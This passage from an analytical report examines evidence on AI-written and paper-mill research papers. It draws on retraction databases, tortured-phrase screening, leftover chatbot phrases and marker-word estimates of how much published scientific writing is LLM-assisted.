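|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,901 | – | – |
| 2022 | just under 6,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | 13,161 | over 14,000 | – |
| 2024 | 6,013 (incomplete) | over 10,000 | about 8,400 |
| 2025 | 5,067 (incomplete) | over 9,000 | 6,844 |

The 2022 figure is from Slaw's *Not a Good Year for Research Integrity* (2024). The RetractBASE figure for 2024 is calculated from the 18.5% fall in notices it reported for 2025. Travis expected the final total for 2025 to be close to the one for 2022, which would be perhaps 6,000.

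The databases' retraction counts for 2024 and 2025 differ widely, with Amend's well over 50% higher than Retraction Watch's. But retractions fell from 2023 to 2024 in both databases that cover those years, and from 2024 to 2025 in all three.

A fall from 2023 means little by itself, because Hindawi produced most of that year's total. Comparing 2019 with 2025 avoids the problem, since Hindawi retracted very few papers in the first year and none in the second. Retraction Watch's total roughly doubled over those six years, if 2025 ends up near 6,000. On the trend that Richardson and colleagues found, with retracted papers doubling every 3.3 years, it should have grown by a factor of 2^(6/3.3) ≈ 3.5, to about 10,200. The slower growth that Venturini and colleagues measured implies a factor of about 2.7, or 7,900. (Both trends date papers by when they appeared rather than when journals retracted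 them, so this is a rough test.)

Retractions in 2025 were therefore below the no-AI trend. Amend's higher count of 9,000 for 2025 weakens this conclusion a little. If that count is more accurate and Retraction Watch's figure for 2019 is complete, retractions grew by a factor of 3.1 from 2019 to 2025, which is between the two trends. No combination of these figures puts 2025 above the faster trend.

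There is no annual total for 2026 yet, but the growth of the Retraction Watch database is a rough guide. It held about 45,000 retractions in December 2023, more than 55,000 in February 2025 and over 65,000 by mid-2026. That is about 8,600 additions a year in the first period and 7,500 in the second. The additions include older retractions that the compilers entered late, especially from 2023, but they show no sign of a new surge.

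RetractBASE also reports that the number of retracted articles, as opposed to notices, fell from 3,715 in 2024 to 1,473 in 2025, and calls this "151% fewer". The real fall is 60%, and the compilers seem to have divided by the 2025 figure instead of the 2024 one. The report also doesn't explain why there were more than four times as many notices as retracted articles. RetractBASE probably files each article under the year it was published, so 1,473 would be the number of papers from 2025 that journals have already retracted. Most of the 60% fall would then be due to the delay between publication and retraction. Mistakes in this kind of work are not rare. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted in late November that someone else's report on retractions had been reissued with corrections.

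### When more retractions mean better policing

Ivan Oransky, cofounder of Retraction Watch, told Bradford, in *Rising Retraction Rates*, that the long rise in retractions probably has more to do with the number of people looking for fraud than with fraud itself. More papers are now online, and more software can compare text and images. Oransky compares retractions to cancer screening, without which a disease looks much rarer than it is. Jennifer Byrne, the cancer researcher who worked on the *BMJ* screening study, also sees the rise as a good sign.

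Policing can greatly affect how many papers a journal retracts. In September 2024 Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from *Heliyon*, a very large Elsevier journal, because of concerns about quality. According to Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns*, Elsevier audited the journal, which then retracted more than 650 articles, and Clarivate lifted the hold. RetractBASE has 24 retractions at *Heliyon* in 2024 and 612 notices in 2025, so the audit of this one journal produced about 9% of all the notices RetractBASE found for 2025. The bad papers were already in the journal, but Elsevier now had a strong commercial reason to look for them.

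Retractions can accumulate at a journal that takes no new papers. Taylor & Francis closed *Bioengineered* to submissions in July 2025 while it investigated suspected paper-mill activity. In October 2026 the journal retracted 119 more papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). These will count towards the 2026 total, although all were submitted at least 15 months earlier.

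Publishers also differ in how readily they retract. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* reports about 4 retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier and 27 at PLOS, the publisher of *PLOS ONE*. Its author, Jonas Oppenlaender, attributes such gaps partly to editorial culture and detection methods, in comments quoted in Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds*. PLOS's higher rate therefore probably doesn't mean that it attracts seven times as much fraud.

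Likewise, retractions may have declined after 2023 because there was less fraud to find, or because no other publisher has investigated itself as thoroughly as Wiley did at Hindawi. Oransky doesn't find the recent numbers reassuring. He told Bradford that paper mills had been the gasoline on the fire and that "AI is an accelerant".

### How long a retraction takes

The delay before retraction is a more serious problem for testing the volume claim. *Characteristics of retracted articles with computer-aided or computer-generated content* (Li, Li and Ding, 2025) provides the best figure for papers with machine-made text. Among 1,743 such papers in medicine, the mean time from publication to retraction was 545 days, or about 18 months.

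By 5 December 2026, only the 2025 papers published before about 8 June had been out for at least 545 days, and they made up less than half of the year's output. Most fakes from 2025 would therefore not yet appear in the retraction records, even if journals eventually caught all of them.

The wait depends on the publisher. The next table applies the median delays from *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* to a paper published on 1 July 2025.

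| Publisher | Median delay | When the paper reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 41 days | August 2025 |
| Elsevier | 558 days | January 2027 |
| Springer Nature | 643 days | April 2027 |
| Taylor & Francis | 758 days | July 2027 |
| Wiley | 940 days | January 2028 |
| PLOS | 1,568 days | October 2029 |

IEEE is fast enough to give an early warning, but it is also the publisher whose notices usually give no reason.

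These delays probably understate how long journals will take to retract recent papers, because the data include only papers already retracted. A 2024 paper that a journal retracts in 2029 would not be counted yet. The 545 days also come largely from Hindawi, which retracted papers in huge batches. A publisher investigating one paper at a time may take longer.

Zhou and colleagues found that journals had retracted more papers published in 2022 than in any other year, about 12,000 (43 in every 10,000). The rate is lower for later years in every field, but they warn that this is probably because investigations of those papers are unfinished. The retraction records therefore cannot yet show whether fewer fake papers were published in 2024 than in 2022.

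The retraction totals do offer some evidence about 2023, though. Counting back 545 days from the middle of 2025 puts the publication of a typical paper retracted that year in early January 2024, about a year after ChatGPT's release. If paper mills had started using LLMs at once and flooded journals, the 2025 totals should have begun to rise. They did not, which is weak evidence against a sudden flood in the first year but little evidence either way about a slower increase.

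### Springer Nature's figures

One way to deal with the delay is to compare papers that have had equal time to be caught. Springer Nature publishes figures that allow this on its *Research Integrity* web page. The company retracted 2,923 papers in 2024 and 1,462 in 2025, and its figures separate recent papers from older ones.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published | over 482,000 | 539,000 |
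| All retractions | 2,923 | 1,462 |
| Retractions of papers from that year or the year before | 1,126 | 628 |
| Retractions of older papers | 1,797 | 833 |

The third row is the useful one because it shows how many papers Springer Nature retracted within two years of publication. That count fell by 44%, although the number of articles published rose by 12%. If AI had greatly increased the number of easily caught fakes in the company's journals in 2024 and 2025, the count should have risen.

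Other explanations are possible. The company may have stopped more fakes before publication, in which case mills could have sent it far more of them without changing this row. It may also have investigated fewer papers, or AI may have made the fakes harder to catch, as the detection claim predicts. The company also produced these figures itself, and it has an interest in appearing to have the problem under control. Even so, they are the closest thing in the retraction records to a fair comparison over time, and they are evidence against the volume claim.

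### The "computer-generated content" tag

Retraction totals don't separate papers made with AI from the rest, but one of Retraction Watch's reason codes seems to. Sokolov (2026), in *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026*, found the code "Computer-Aided Content or Computer-Generated Content" on 23.6% of the papers retracted in 2025. None of the tagged papers were from Hindawi. Sokolov calls the 23.6% the "AI-content share" and concludes that computer-generated content is now a lasting cause of retractions throughout publishing.

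That share of Retraction Watch's incomplete total for 2025 is about 1,200 papers. The tag also covers papers that no LLM wrote, so this figure alone is not strong evidence that AI fraud is common. According to its log of changes, Retraction Watch added the tag on 21 October 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It was then called "Randomly Generated Content" and was meant for papers with text or data from programs such as SCIgen and Mathgen, which assemble nonsense computer science and mathematics papers from stock phrases. On 28 February 2025, Retraction Watch gave the tag its present name and widened the definition to any content made with a text generator, a randomising algorithm or generative AI, with ChatGPT as one of the examples.

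The tag covers at least three things: nonsense from the older programs, whole papers invented by an LLM, and real studies whose authors used an LLM for some of the text, which is not necessarily fraud.

Older papers make up much of the data in the study by Li and colleagues. Publication of their 1,743 tagged papers peaked in 2022, too early for ChatGPT, and retractions peaked in 2023. Many of the papers were in Hindawi's journals, especially the *Journal of Healthcare Engineering*. *Mapping retracted articles and exploring regional differences in China, 2012–2023* also lists "randomly generated content" among the most common miscellaneous reasons for retracting Chinese papers. Its data end before the tag was renamed.

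One likely reason so many Hindawi papers got the tag is that Hindawi's standard notice mentioned incoherent text. If the compilers took their codes from that notice, they would have tagged papers whose text nobody had individually judged to be machine-made.

*Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* (2026) does not account for this history. It treats tagged papers retracted from November 2022 onwards as the work of generative AI. It gives the median delay between publication and retraction for such papers as about 600 days. By that figure, a typical tagged paper retracted before late July 2024 was published before ChatGPT existed. The preprint's conclusion that generative AI has "effectively industrialized" fraud therefore rests partly on papers that generative AI is unlikely to have written. It should have selected papers by publication date instead.

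Sokolov's result holds up better. Leaving out Hindawi removes the largest batch of old papers, and the typical paper retracted in 2025 is recent enough for an LLM to have written it. But other publishers have also been retracting old papers. More than half of Springer Nature's retractions in 2025 were of papers from before January 2024, and RetractBASE shows large increases in 2025 at *PLOS ONE* and the *Journal of Intelligent & Fuzzy Systems*. To estimate LLM use from the 23.6%, someone would have to sort the tagged papers by publication date and then examine the text, for instance for words that LLMs overuse.

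RetractBASE's figure on the same subject is harder to interpret. Its category "Computer-Generated Content" grew by 210% in 2025, more than any other except citation issues, which grew by 221%. RetractBASE builds its categories from Retraction Watch's codes, so some of that growth may come from the new name and wider definition that Retraction Watch introduced that February. Retraction Watch revised the definitions of dozens of codes on the same day, and the one for referencing now explicitly mentions fabricated references, which may have affected the citation category too. Real growth is also plausible, because journals only began to retract LLM-written papers in any number after 2023, but the percentage doesn't separate it from the effect of the new definitions.

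Some cases clearly involve LLMs. In early 2025 the journal *Neurosurgical Review* retracted 129 papers within weeks, after receiving a flood of AI-generated commentaries and letters to the editor, according to KnowledgeWorks Global's *The Year in Research Integrity*. Most of the papers came from Saveetha University in Chennai, India. Commentaries and letters are short and need no data, so an LLM can write a complete one. The case matches Kendall and Teixeira da Silva's prediction of masses of AI-written papers from ambitious authors, although it involves only one journal.

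At about the same time, Retraction Watch's separate list of papers with evidence of ChatGPT writing had nearly 100 entries, compared with 1,743 tagged papers in medicine alone. The list is certainly too short, because it depends on visible evidence such as leftover chatbot phrases, and the tag is too broad. The number of retracted papers that an LLM wrote is probably between the two, but the records do not allow a closer estimate.

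Counts by subject can mislead in a similar way, because a paper about AI was not necessarily written by AI. Zhou and colleagues found that retractions in research on "AI-enhanced learning" were nearly 300 times as frequent as in science overall. The overall rate is about 12 in 10,000, so journals have retracted roughly 35% of papers on the topic. Paper mills evidently favored the subject, perhaps because a fashionable topic is easy to place in a special issue, but that doesn't show they used AI to write the papers.

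### What journals gave as reasons in 2025

*Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies*, an analysis by the publisher MDPI, describes the same year differently. MDPI's staff downloaded Retraction Watch's data in January 2026 and assigned each 2025 retraction one main reason.

| Main reason | Share of 2025 retractions |
|---|---|
| Compromised peer review or paper mills | 43% |
| Citation manipulation | 23% |
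| Image and data manipulation | 15% |
| Everything else | 19% |

AI is not among the three largest categories, despite Sokolov's 23.6%. The two analyses use the same database but count differently. Sokolov counted every paper with the tag, including those also retracted for other reasons. MDPI's staff classified each paper by its most serious problem, and they explain that they would put an AI-generated paper with manipulated citations and a rigged review under peer review. Many of Sokolov's tagged papers are probably in MDPI's 43%.

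MDPI's figures call for some caution because it is a large publisher with retractions of its own, and it used the article to describe its screening tools. Its staff also had to judge which problem was worst, often from notices that publishers had kept vague for fear of being sued. Still, the method doesn't obviously favour peer review over AI as a category, and the result fits the earlier evidence that paper mills depend on getting past editors and reviewers.

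The comparison also shows why a tag can't establish a cause. Suppose a paper mill uses an LLM to write a paper and pays a guest editor to accept it. Sokolov would count the retraction as AI content, and MDPI would count it as compromised peer review. Both would be right, but neither tag would show whether the mill would have produced a similar fake without the LLM.

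## Checking for tortured phrases and leftover chatbot text

Retraction records depend on journals deciding to act, so researchers can also search the papers themselves for wording that no careful author would leave in. Some of it is garbled synonyms from rewording software, which people used to disguise copied text long before ChatGPT. The rest is leftover chatbot output addressed to the user.

### Where tortured phrases come from

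Plagiarism checkers compare a manuscript with existing text. A plagiarist can get past them with a text spinner, a website that replaces words with synonyms. Spinners also replace words within technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" may come out as "counterfeit consciousness", and "random forest", a standard statistical method, as "arbitrary timberland". Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov named these garbled terms in *Tortured phrases* (2021). They noticed the first ones by chance and found more by reading other papers that contained them. Then they entered the correct terms into Spinbot, a free spinner that had been online for about a decade, and got the same tortured phrases back.

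In May 2021 Cabanac and colleagues searched Dimensions, a large database of scholarly papers, for 30 tortured phrases. The journal with the most hits was Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. One of its papers, on nursing after heart valve surgery, included the circuit diagram of a water leak detector and a garbled version of the text that originally went with it. Another spelled out CNN, which in computer science means "convolutional neural network", as "Cable News Network". The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had dropped from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. The team estimated that the journal had accepted around 500 questionable papers. Nobody had commented on PubPeer about any of the 1,078 papers they collected from it.

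At first the team suspected that language models were involved. They ran a GPT-2 detector on the abstracts of 389 papers that the journal had accepted in under 30 days, and 81% scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Only 3% of about 139,000 abstracts from 2021 Elsevier papers scored that high. But 36% of a sample of Chinese abstracts that the team had translated with Google Translate did too, so a high score could also result from machine translation.

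Cabanac now attributes tortured phrases to spinners alone. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* describes a February 2022 paper that used "attractive resonance" for "magnetic resonance". The publisher, Sage, suggested in its retraction notice that an LLM might have produced such phrases. Cabanac objected that his group could reproduce tortured phrases with Spinbot but not with LLMs, and that the paper predated ChatGPT. Sage corrected the notice in January 2026.

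### The Problematic Paper Screener

Cabanac also built the Problematic Paper Screener, software that searches about 130 million papers in Dimensions every week for signs of trouble. According to its *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page, the screener flags a paper with at least five tortured phrases, or with one obvious case such as "sign to clamor" (signal to noise). A person then checks the paper, because it may only be quoting such phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article about dubious papers in visualization research, quotes so many that its author expected the screener to flag it.

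The threshold is five because many of the phrases also occur in innocent text. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* gives the number of papers that match each phrase. "Corvus corone", listed as a possible garbling of "crow search algorithm", appears in 4,621 papers, but it is also the scientific name of the carrion crow. "In the presence of N2", listed as a garbling of "under nitrogen", matches 5,077 papers and is a normal phrase in chemistry. Only 3% of the papers with at least one listed phrase are flagged.

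As of 2023, the screener had flagged more than 12,000 papers using about 4,000 phrases, according to *Year after year*, a study of computer science conferences that kept accepting such papers. By January 2025 it had found nearly 19,000 with at least five tortured phrases each, according to *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025), an article by its makers in The Conversation. Journals have retracted few of the flagged papers. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) counted about 2,900 retractions among more than 18,000 flagged papers, or 16%.

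The rise from 12,000 to 19,000 doesn't show that people were publishing more of these papers, because the list of phrases was growing too. It had passed 7,000 by 2025, according to Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. The list therefore grew by about 75%, and the number of flagged papers by a little under 60%. The screener searches old papers as well as new ones, so each added phrase can turn up papers from years ago, and the longer list could explain the whole increase. (More recent figures for the list disagree. Retraction Watch put it at over 8,000 terms in early 2026, but the public list had 6,545 tortured phrases that June. The higher number may include other kinds of suspicious wording.)

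### Tortured phrases after 2022

LLMs make spinners unnecessary. A spinner needs an existing text to disguise, but AI models "can produce text out of whole cloth", as Cabanac and his co-authors wrote in an early 2022 article quoted by the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. When Gao and colleagues ran ChatGPT's abstracts through a plagiarism checker, it found little matching text. LLMs may also do a better job of rewording stolen text, as *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) points out. If paper mills switched to LLMs, tortured phrases should have become rarer in papers written from 2023 onwards, even if fraud was just as common.

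The available data don't show whether that happened. A set of French slides, *Signalement d'articles scientifiques non fiables par traque de marqueurs de fake science*, gives a rate for one year of publication. As of October 2023, the screener had flagged 3 in every 10,000 papers published in 2021, and 68% of the flagged papers had authors in India. One year can't show a trend, and none of the studies above gives the same rate for 2023 or later. Cabanac told Retraction Watch that papers containing tortured phrases were still coming out, and he thought LLMs might eventually pick up the phrases from those papers.

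Even a clear fall in tortured phrases would be hard to interpret, because publishers now use the same list to screen manuscripts. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* names Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature and, since 2021, Taylor & Francis among its users. Fewer tortured phrases in print might mean that publishers are stopping these papers before publication. Paper mills can also download the list, and they have shown interest in such tools. Adam Day told Popular Science that when Clear Skies released its Papermill Alarm in 2022, the first academic to ask about it was a paper miller who wanted to check his products before submitting them.

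A better test would apply one fixed list of phrases to all the manuscripts publishers received each year, including those they rejected. If tortured phrases became rarer in these submissions too, publishers' screening could not be the explanation. Showing whether the mills had shrunk or only changed their tools would still require a separate measure of fraud. Day said he saw no significant change in the trend for mill papers.

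### What chatbots leave behind

Authors who paste in a chatbot's reply without reading it can leave in phrases such as "As of my last knowledge update", ChatGPT's warning that its training data ended on a certain date. Human authors have no reason to write this. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reports that a 2024 search for the phrase found only one match from 2020. A match is therefore much better evidence of a chatbot than one tortured phrase is of a spinner.

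Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, searched for that phrase and for "I don't have access to real-time data" on Google Scholar, a free search engine that lists student essays and unreviewed manuscripts alongside journal articles. The search returned 227 papers. The team read them together and excluded 88 whose authors had declared their use of AI or had a legitimate reason for the phrase, such as quoting a chatbot, which left 139.

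| Where the paper appeared | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Journals outside the main indexes | 89 | 64% |
| Indexed journals | 19 | 14% |
| Student papers in university databases | 19 | 14% |
| Working papers | 12 | 9% |

So only about one in seven was in the kind of journal that universities usually count. This partly fits Kendall and Teixeira da Silva's forecast that AI-written papers would easily get published in journals with little real review, though 139 papers are not the "masses" they predicted. Many had also spread to other websites. Haider and colleagues found the 27 papers on environmental topics at 56 other web addresses, so a retraction by the original journal would leave many copies online.

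The word "fabricated" in the title overstates the evidence. Haider and colleagues judged whether authors had hidden their use of a chatbot but did not check whether the research took place, so some of the 139 papers may report real studies. The 19 student papers are also unlikely to come from paper mills.

Two collections come from continuous searches of the same kind. Retraction Watch's *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing* had 92 numbered papers in mid-2026, one of them listed twice, plus two peer reviews and an author's reply to reviewers. It had barely changed in size since early 2025. More than 20 of the papers come from conferences held in 2023, and none from a conference with a later year in its name. The compilers may have added fewer cases, so the list doesn't show that authors stopped making this mistake after 2023.

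The larger collection is Academ-AI, run by Alex Glynn, a librarian at the University of Louisville. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analysed the first 500 examples (449 journal articles and 51 conference papers). Glynn has since added more, and Stanford METRICS's *Alex Glynn* profile put the total at "hundreds" in 2026. He searches Google Scholar for typical chatbot phrases and reads each result in context. About half of the 500 mentioned the date when the chatbot's knowledge ended, and 32% contained some version of "Certainly, here is". One article in a journal on surfaces began its introduction with "a possible introduction for your topic". The journal eventually retracted it, but journals corrected or retracted very few of the 500, and one correction left the chatbot's text in place.

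Large publishers accounted for 13% of the journal articles and 88% of the conference papers, mostly at IEEE conferences. Glynn also reports that undeclared AI text seems to appear in journals with higher fees and more citations, which ought to have the resources to catch it. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because only 82 of the 449 articles were in journals listed by the ranking he used for citations, and those journals are very large. Their median output in 2023 was 363 papers, compared with 42 for other ranked journals. A journal that publishes more papers has more chances to let a bad one through, even if its editors are just as careful.

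Another 34 of the 500 had publication dates before 2022, too early for ChatGPT. Glynn kept them because no reputable database confirmed the dates, and a dishonest publisher can falsify dates. Even counting papers by year is therefore unreliable for the least reputable publishers.

### Why the careless get caught

These collections give only a minimum for the number of papers with undisclosed chatbot text. A telltale phrase reaches print only if the author, any co-authors, the reviewers and the editor all miss it or let it pass, and it is counted only if someone then searches for those exact words. Glynn can't find a paper this way if its author deleted the telltale sentence. Known signs can also become less common once people point them out. Geng and Trotta, in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that this happened in abstracts with "delve", a word ChatGPT overused, soon after it was pointed out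 in early 2024. Undisclosed use is certainly far more common than a few hundred papers. An analysis of 5.2 million papers found a big gap between how many researchers use AI and how many admit it, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026).

The papers that get caught are also a poor sample of the rest. Suppose that paper mills and honest researchers each publish 10,000 papers with undisclosed chatbot text. If the mills leave a telltale phrase in one paper per thousand and the researchers in ten per thousand, the collections will contain 10 mill papers and 100 honest ones. Mills have a commercial reason to proofread, but those that sold papers to Hindawi journals often didn't, so the bias could also run the other way. Nobody has measured how often either group leaves such phrases in, so the collections can't show what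 share of AI-written papers is fraudulent.

### The volume and detection claims

Leftover chatbot phrases are almost useless for testing the volume claim. They hardly existed before ChatGPT, so their number was bound to rise after its release, whether or not the number of fake papers did. Tortured phrases predate ChatGPT, but their totals depend on how many phrases are on the search list and how many manuscripts publishers filter out.

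These two signs are more relevant to the claim about detection. Reviewers and editors let through "counterfeit consciousness" in 2021 and "Certainly, here is" in 2024, though any attentive reader would have noticed either phrase. Both got through because reviewers and editors didn't read carefully, so they aren't evidence that AI text had become too good to detect. Cabanac and colleagues made a similar point in 2021, arguing that editors should have caught the most blatant examples before peer review.

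A mill that uses LLMs no longer produces the garbled synonyms that made spun papers easy to find, but this probably weakens detection only slightly. Day estimated that up to 2% of papers in 2022 came from mills, or 200 in every 10,000, while the screener had flagged only 3 in 10,000 papers from 2021. At that rate, even if every flagged paper came from a mill, tortured phrases would have exposed only about 1.5% of mill output. The true share is higher because the list was still incomplete in 2023. But even if the screener had missed nine out of ten spun papers, the share would be only 15%, and the great majority of mill papers would have contained no tortured phrases.

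## Checking marker words for machine-assisted writing

Most people who write with an LLM don't leave "Certainly, here is" in the finished paper, but their vocabulary still changes. LLMs use some ordinary words, such as "delve", "crucial" and "underscore", much more often than scientists used to, and researchers call these marker words. A marker word doesn't prove that an LLM helped write a particular paper, since people used all of these words before ChatGPT. But a sudden jump in their use across millions of papers gives a rough idea of how many authors had help from an LLM.

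### Counting excess words

During the COVID pandemic, statisticians estimated its death toll by comparing all deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied the same idea to words. They used 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and listed in PubMed. For a given word in 2024, the method has three steps:

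1. Find the share of abstracts that contained the word in 2021 and in 2022.
2. Extend the change between those years to 2024. If the word was becoming rarer, assume that it stayed at its 2022 level. The expected share is therefore p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0).
3. Subtract the expected share from the observed one. The gap is the minimum share of abstracts that went through an LLM, provided nothing else made the word more popular.

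Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched for 80 words in the full text of 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. One of the words, "crucial", appeared in 29.8% of articles from 2021 and 30.0% of those from 2022. At that rate of increase, it would have appeared in 30.4% of articles in 2024. It actually appeared in 59.5%, which is 29.1 percentage points higher, so LLMs were used in at least 29% of MDPI's articles that year.

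The true share must be higher, partly because some LLM-assisted papers would have contained "crucial" anyway. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) corrects for this. If 30.4% of papers would contain the word without any LLM, only the other 69.6% can add to the gap. Even if every LLM-assisted paper contained "crucial", a gap of 29.1 points would require LLM assistance in at least 29.1 / 69.6 ≈ 42% of papers, up from the earlier minimum of 29%.

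LLM-assisted papers without the word "crucial" may contain another marker word, so counting several words together catches more of them. Kobak and colleagues used two lists with no words in common. A list of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a list of ten common ones, including "across", "insights" and "within", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024 had been processed with an LLM, or about 200,000 papers a year.

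Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, but those changes look different. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. Kobak and colleagues found 190 words with unusual growth in 2021, nearly all of them about the subject of the research, such as "remdesivir". They found 454 in 2024, almost all of them style words such as "notably", whose growth a new disease would not explain. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, compared marker words with plainer words of similar meaning. From 2022 to 2024, the share of papers with "delve" in the title, abstract or keywords rose by 1,360%, compared with 9% for "investigate".

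### Estimating a mixture

The other main method starts from examples of LLM writing. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, studied 1.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and journal articles from January 2020 to September 2024. They proceeded as follows:

1. Collect text from papers written before ChatGPT.
2. Produce LLM versions with the same content. An LLM reduces a real paragraph to an outline, then writes a new paragraph from the outline.
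3. Measure how often each word occurs in the human sentences and in the LLM sentences.
4. Take a new set of papers and find the mixture of human and LLM sentences that best explains its words.

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 5% of LLM sentences and 2% of the sentences in a new set of papers. That 2% is the rate we would expect if 25% of the new sentences came from an LLM, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. Other words will give slightly different estimates, so the method uses the whole vocabulary and finds the LLM share that makes the observed sentences most probable. This is called maximum likelihood estimation.

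The team tested the method on mixtures whose LLM share they knew, from 0% to 25%, and its estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. It also produced false positives, putting the LLM share at 2.4% in computer science and 2.5% in mathematics for papers from November 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected them. By September 2024 the estimates for abstracts were 22.5% and 7.7%. An error of that size hardly matters for computer science, but it could account for about a third of the mathematics figure.

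Mixture methods rely on examples of LLM text that researchers generate, but scientists may use different models or instructions. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams using these methods estimated the share of machine-assisted computer science abstracts from early 2024 at 18% and 35%. Counting excess words avoids this problem because it needs no examples of LLM text, but it relies more heavily on a guess about how people would have written without LLMs.

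### Estimates from 2023 to 2025

Gray made the first estimate for all of science, putting the LLM-assisted share of 2023 articles at slightly over 1%, or at least 60,000 papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) put the share for 2024 at about 12%. Gray used a cautious version of the excess-word count, which assumed that the fastest yearly growth from before ChatGPT would have continued. On that assumption, about 849,000 papers from 2024 should have contained at least two of eight marker words, but 1.58 million did. As a check, Gray ran the same search for "red", "blue" and "yellow", and found no surplus of papers containing two of the colours.

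The increase from 1% to 12% is a little uncertain because the two studies used different marker words, and the second left out words that authors were known to have started avoiding. But later work by others also found rapid growth. Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, estimated 57% for 2025 from the full text of papers from four large publishers. Holzwarth and colleagues used nearly 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers and reported 89% for December 2025 alone.

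| Estimate | What it covers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Articles in all fields, mostly full text | 1.2–1.6% | 12% | – |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | – | at least 13.5% | – |
| Liang and colleagues | Sentences in computer science abstracts | – | 22.5% (September) | – |
| Siler | Full text, four publishers | 12% | 36% | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% |
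| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers, full text | 19% | 52% | 77% |

The rows measure different things. An estimate for full papers is higher than one for abstracts because a paper counts even if its author used an LLM for only one section. Liang and colleagues estimate a share of sentences, so more than 22.5% of the abstracts may contain some LLM text. Holzwarth and colleagues also try to estimate the actual share rather than a minimum. They choose the set of marker words that gives the highest lower bound, and argue that the set is so large that nearly every LLM-assisted paper will contain at least one of its words.

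In simulations, their method came within two points of the right answer. But the simulations took the frequency of each word in human writing as known, while for real papers from 2025 the team had to project it from 2018–2022. A small error in that projection can change the estimate a lot. In one version of the analysis, 95% of the papers from 2025 contained at least one marker word and the estimated LLM share was 68%, which implies that about 84% would have contained one without LLMs. If that figure was really 90%, because people had picked up some of these words from reading LLM text, the estimate would fall to (95 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that some authors avoid marker words, which pushes the estimate the other way. Their results also agree fairly well with a Wiley survey in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used LLMs to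 help with writing. It seems safe to say that most biomedical papers from late 2025 involved an LLM, but the 89% estimate is less certain.

Which fields show the largest increase depends on the measure. Gray's marker words were 3.7 times as common in engineering in 2024 as before ChatGPT, but only 1.3 times as common in law, history and philosophy. Kousha and Thelwall also found the fastest growth in science and engineering. But those fields had rarely used such words before, so a small increase in use multiplies the rate many times. In mathematics, the share of papers with "delve" rose more than thirtyfold from 2022 to 2024, but only to 0.72%, while in the arts and humanities it reached 1.67%. When Thelwall and Kousha measured the increase in percentage points instead, some social science journals ranked near the top and many life science journals near the bottom.

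Rates also differ widely between journals. Kobak and colleagues found a minimum of 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together and 21% for MDPI's journals. Siler found higher rates at young for-profit publishers and lower-ranked universities. Kobak and colleagues suggest that authors may use LLMs to write low-effort articles for journals with quick or simplified review. They also give a less suspicious explanation, which is that quick journals publish a paper sooner after it is written, so any new habit shows up there first.

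### Why LLM-assisted papers are not fake papers

Marker words can't show whether a researcher misused an LLM. An honest researcher who has an LLM translate a paper from Korean leaves the same marker words as a paper mill that has one invent a paper. Gray acknowledges this and thinks most of the use may be innocuous polishing or translation. When Gray's first estimate appeared, Scientific American reported it alongside some scientists' fear that researchers were misusing chatbots.

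Results by country suggest that much of this LLM use is help with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of the biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries in 2025 were LLM-assisted, compared with 72% from the rest of the world. The figure was 28% for the United Kingdom and 85% for South Korea. Before ChatGPT, papers from outside the English-speaking countries used fewer marker words. In 2022, 79% of them contained at least one, compared with 92% of papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the figures were 95% and 96%, which fits with authors using LLMs to make their English more like that of native speakers. Kobak and colleagues point out that some of the remaining difference between countries may come from native speakers noticing and deleting odd words. In either case, anyone who treated marker words as a sign of fraud would mostly accuse people writing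 in a second language.

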